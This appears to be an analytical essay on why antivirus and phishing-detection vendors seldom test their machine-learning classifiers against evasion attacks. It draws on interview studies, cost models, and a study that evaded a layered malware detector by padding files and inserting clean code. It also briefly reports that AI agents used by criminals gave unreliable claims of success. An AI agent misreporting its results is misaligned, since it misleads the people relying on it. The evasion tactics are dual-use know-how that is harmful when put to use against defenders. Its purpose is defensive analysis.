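No major product test or law clearly requires vendors to attack their own classifiers, so their managers, engineers and customers decide whether it happens. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why so few companies defend their machine-learning models. They found that developers had little reason to learn about attacks, couldn't judge the risk, and worked in organisations that put other goals first.

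### Why ordinary developers don't test

Mink and colleagues recruited the participants through Upwork, a freelancing site. They left security out of the job offer to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it. Nearly half of the participants didn't know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

Most participants learned what a project, employer or degree required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing emails. One engineer, who had worked on radar for a defence contractor, considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Participants who had come across attacks on models knew of them mostly from research papers, which they found hard to apply, or from podcasts and blogs, which covered attacks more than defences.

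Participants also had trouble judging the risk. They routinely measured accuracy, but only one had tested a model against such attacks, and none monitored a live model for them. One data scientist offered colleagues a treat if they could break a new model. This resembles a robustness test, but people typing in odd inputs will miss much of what a systematic search would find. Another participant, whose company let outsiders send inputs to its models, believed that creating an adversarial example would require access to the company's internal systems. An attacker could have created one with the access outsiders already had.

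The way companies organised the work made things worse. Data scientists often didn't know how another team had collected their training data, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had protected it against poisoning. Several assumed that securing the model was the security staff's job, and a data science manager in banking said the data science and security teams had never worked on a project together. Companies also had to weigh defences against deadlines, budgets and accuracy. One participant thought a bank would reject any defence that made its model less accurate, because the bank would lose money.

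Some developers may also be overconfident. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier write-up of the start-up interviews by Bieringer's team, seven of 15 participants doubted that real attackers had the motive or ability to target their models. Nine believed they already had something in place that worked as a defence, but the researchers didn't evaluate whether it did.

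### How far this applies to security vendors

None of the 20 people in Mink and colleagues' study who disclosed their field worked on a security product. The closest was a data scientist who worked on defence intelligence. The data scientist's team saw attacks on models "all the time" and included specialists in machine-learning security. Even so, clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to convince its data suppliers that the attacks were real. The data scientist thought adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year in total.

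Anderson (2021) said in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* that models get little security attention "aside from full-scale security products". He made this exception in passing, in the summary of a talk, and he worked at Microsoft, which sells such products. But the exception is plausible, because malware analysts deal with evasion every day. Ignorance of attacks is therefore probably a small barrier at established vendors. Divided teams, deadlines and budgets are more likely to matter, since selling security products doesn't remove them.

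A small vendor may be more like the companies in the interviews, especially if it licenses its detection engine from someone else. Kumar and colleagues found that organisations tended to leave security to their suppliers. One respondent bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular programming libraries were secure against manipulation. A vendor that licenses its engine could easily assume that the engine's developer had tested it.

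### Obstacles to regular testing

A robustness test requires expertise in both machine learning and malware. The data scientists who train a classifier may not know how criminals disguise files, and the analysts who do know may have no access to the model. Unless a manager makes someone responsible for attacking each new version, each group can assume the other is doing it.

Frequent retraining quickly makes test results outdated. An attack on the open detector OBELISK would have taken one machine 20 days, and a vendor that retrained weekly would have replaced its model at least twice in that time. A large vendor could use 20 machines and finish in a day, but someone would still have to interpret the results every week.

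Retraining also interferes with attackers, which some researchers treat as a reason to worry less. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical when the model keeps changing. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) explains that attacks take time to build and may stop working once the model has changed enough. But Lei and colleagues evaded Google's phishing filter every time even though Google retrained it daily, so retraining helps only if it removes the weakness the attacker is using.

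Producing altered files that still work, and checking that they do, takes a lot of effort. Good public tools exist for attacking static classifiers, but Ponte and colleagues knew of no equally stable tool for attacking classifiers that analyse behaviour. Some published methods have no public code, and others depend on Cuckoo, a sandbox discontinued in 2021. A vendor that wanted to test a behavioural classifier would probably have to write the attack itself.

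Ponte and colleagues ran files in an emulator, a program that imitates Windows. The emulator took about 8.1 seconds per file and produced successful reports for 78,084 of roughly 100,000 training files. At that speed, one machine would take about 94 days to check a million altered files, and a vendor would need another method for the files the emulator couldn't handle.

AI agents may reduce the labour of testing, as they apparently did for the criminals whose laboratory Sophos found in 2026. A vendor's agents would also have the advantage of seeing the classifier's scores. They would probably save more work in writing attack programs than in running files in sandboxes. People would also have to check the agents' claims of success, which were unreliable in the Sophos case.

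Vendors also lack an agreed way to measure the result. Researchers usually count an attacker's queries, but Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) show in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that this can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. The attack with the fewest queries may therefore have taken the most working time. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

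Without a good estimate of how much effort an evasion takes, an engineer will have trouble persuading a manager to delay a release because of it. A delay over false alarms is much easier to justify, because customers notice them immediately. When Ponte and colleagues collected signatures for their detector, they discarded every rule that flagged even one clean training file, although some of these rules detected a lot of malware. A vendor under similar pressure will hesitate to use adversarial training, which lowered Magika's accuracy by two percentage points. If it expects to reject the fix, it may see little point in running the test.

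### The argument for low priority

A vendor may also have reasonably decided that its security staff have more urgent work. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, practitioners have not made these defences a priority because real attackers use simple tactics. Their paper grew out of a 2022 seminar where people from industry repeatedly told researchers that "real attackers guess".

To see whether this was true, the team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They also obtained data from what appears to be the same commercial phishing detector that NIST's taxonomy describes. In July 2022 alone, the detector's results were uncertain for 9,000 web pages (NIST's taxonomy gives the figure as 4,600). Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found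 tricks that had been known for decades.

Attackers have good reason to use methods that take little effort. Raff and colleagues point out that a criminal can hide malware from antivirus products with an ordinary packing tool, without building an attack on the classifier. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither see the gradients of a network monitor's model nor query the system, and describes the most practical attacks as simple changes that require no knowledge of the model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that attackers can also target a deployed model without altering its inputs.

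Vendors also have less reason to worry about each classifier when a product has several layers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as an example. Its early layers stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so spammers get little feedback about what went wrong.

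Raff and colleagues turn the argument into a calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

z = A × p

With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the company can afford to lose 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a missed attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the same comparison gives

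z = rpA ÷ (1 − p + rp)

If r is 10, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points. For an antivirus product, r could be much higher, because a ransomware infection usually costs a company far more than a false alarm. The formula leaves out the computation needed to train the robust model, which Raff and colleagues say can easily be 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount. Li and colleagues measured 76.8 times for one malware classifier, not far below that range.

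### Replies to the argument

Even if attackers don't compute gradients, they can still evade a classifier. Skylight did it by pasting in text from a video game. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones, though it assumes this would work much like its own attack on Magika. If criminals prefer simple tricks, a vendor should still test its classifier's robustness, starting with packing and added text.

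The lack of recorded incidents is also weak evidence. An evasion is recorded only if somebody notices it, works out its cause and reports it, and none of Mink and colleagues' participants monitored their models for attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues are cautious about the claim in their own title. In their slides, they return to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

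*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from the same phishing study, citing it as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. It says that over 9,000 phishing sites "evaded" the detector, which is an overstatement because the detector was unsure about the pages and experts reviewed them. But part of the disagreement is about definitions. A blurred logo that gets a page past a classifier is an adversarial example if the attacker blurred it for that purpose, even if the trick is old.

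Attackers without full knowledge of a model may also do better against malware classifiers than the argument suggests. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge, and 100% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge. But in Kaspersky's test of a malware-detection network, attacks developed on substitute models succeeded about as often as the white-box attack.

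Raff works for CrowdStrike but did this research at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. He and his co-authors conclude that robust machine learning was one of the few viable options in the Cylance case, because anyone can buy an antivirus product and study it at home. They don't recommend it in the Proofpoint case, where other parts of the email filter still worked. Their advice to most companies therefore doesn't apply to a vendor that installs its classifier on customers' computers.

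Their argument is also mainly against building robust models. Testing an existing model is a separate and usually smaller expense. A vendor needs a test to use their formula properly, because otherwise it has to guess how many attacks would succeed and how much a repair would reduce accuracy. Raff and colleagues themselves advise companies to list the plausible attacks on each model if they are attractive targets or supply models to others. Apruzzese and colleagues call for bug bounties and more cooperation with researchers. Neither paper does much to justify antivirus vendors never testing.

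### How well layers protect a product

Ponte and colleagues' September 2026 study tests the claim that a product's layers make up for a weak classifier. OBELISK's first stage uses 236 signatures of known malware and a list of 2,648 known Windows files. Its static classifier uses gradient-boosted trees, and its behaviour model is a neural network that takes the emulator's reports as input.

The team trained the static classifier on up to 100,212 files and compared 37 configurations of the detector, each with a false positive rate of about 1%. In the standard configuration, an unfamiliar file that looks clean must go through every stage, so the average check takes at least four seconds. In the other 36, the static classifier can clear a file by itself if the malware score is low enough. Most of these were about ten times faster. One of the quickest to train still detected about 96% of unaltered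 malware, so a vendor that looked only at detection and speed would have chosen it.

The team then attacked every configuration with altered versions of 700 malicious files. The attackers, some better informed than others, padded the files or inserted sections from clean programs. The team counted a file as an evasion if any of the methods available to an attacker disguised it.

In the standard configuration, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Much of this protection therefore depended on secrecy. Many vendors store signatures on the customer's computer, where a determined attacker may be able to extract them.

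The standard configuration was the most robust against almost every type of attacker. In the least robust configurations, the later stages were trained on less data, which saved time. In the configuration that looked best on detection and speed, the behaviour model was trained on only 3,373 reports, compared with 67,611 in the standard configuration. That model stopped almost none of the attacks that had passed the signatures and the static classifier.

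Treating the failures of different layers as independent can overstate how much protection they give together. Suppose signatures, a static classifier and a behaviour model each miss 20% of altered files. If every file goes through all three and their failures are independent, 0.8% get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the static classifier can clear a file by itself, the files it misses never reach the behaviour model, and 4% get through. The figure will be higher if the same changes tend to fool both the signatures and the classifier.

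OBELISK can't show how well a commercial product would do. A large vendor has far more signatures and may have better behavioural detection. But Ponte and colleagues probably underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because they never attacked the behaviour model directly or adjusted their files using the whole detector's verdicts. They also found that even failed attacks slowed the detector, because the altered files were larger and more of them needed emulation.

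Commercial security layers sometimes fail. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, examines phishing messages that people at five companies reported over ten months, all of which had got past every security layer in place. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show what share of phishing the layers stopped. Attackers also used cloaking, which hides a phishing page from security scanners, so some messages may have got through without fooling a classifier.

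### What customers can't see

Even if a vendor pays for testing and builds a more robust classifier, its customers will have trouble telling. Since public product tests don't measure robustness separately, a buyer who sees two products with equal scores may well choose the cheaper one. The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market in 1970. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers have less reason to offer one.

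Clients can influence developers when they know what to ask for. One of Mink and colleagues' participants took security certifications to convince large clients that the company cared about data privacy. But participants thought clients were unlikely to know or care about attacks on models, and in 2023 the researchers knew of no certification on such attacks that clients could have required.

An invented example shows how this affects a vendor's budget. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 business customers, each paying $20,000 a year. A weakness in its classifier leads to 10 extra break-ins a year, each costing the victim $1 million. Testing and repairs would cost the vendor $2 million a year and prevent half of these break-ins. Assume that one in four victims would switch to another vendor after a break-in.

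| Effect of testing and repairs | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Cost to the vendor | $2,000,000 |
| Losses avoided by customers (5 × $1,000,000) | $5,000,000 |
| Revenue the vendor keeps (5 × 25% × $20,000) | $25,000 |

The work is worth more than twice its cost, but nearly all of the benefit goes to customers. The vendor could recover its costs by charging each customer another $200 a year, and customers would still be $300 better off on average. But customers have little reason to pay more if they can't check the vendor's claim that it tests its classifiers and a rival can make the same claim without testing.

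Outside researchers can change this calculation by publishing bypasses. Suppose a public bypass like Skylight's would drive away 5% of the vendor's customers for a year, reducing revenue by $10 million. If testing cut the yearly chance of such a bypass from 25% to 5%, it would save the vendor an average of $2 million a year and pay for itself. Licence terms that stop researchers from naming products weaken this incentive.

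A vendor could publish its evasion rate to prove that it had tested its classifier against attacks. But if it admits that 20% of attacks succeed, it may look worse than a rival that has never measured its own rate, and the rival's sales staff can quote the figure. Publishing the rate might also help attackers, though a percentage reveals much less than the detection rules would.

If a laboratory tested all the leading products under the same conditions and published the results together, no vendor would stand out in this way. Vendors with weak classifiers would have good reason not to take part, so large customers might have to buy only from vendors that do.
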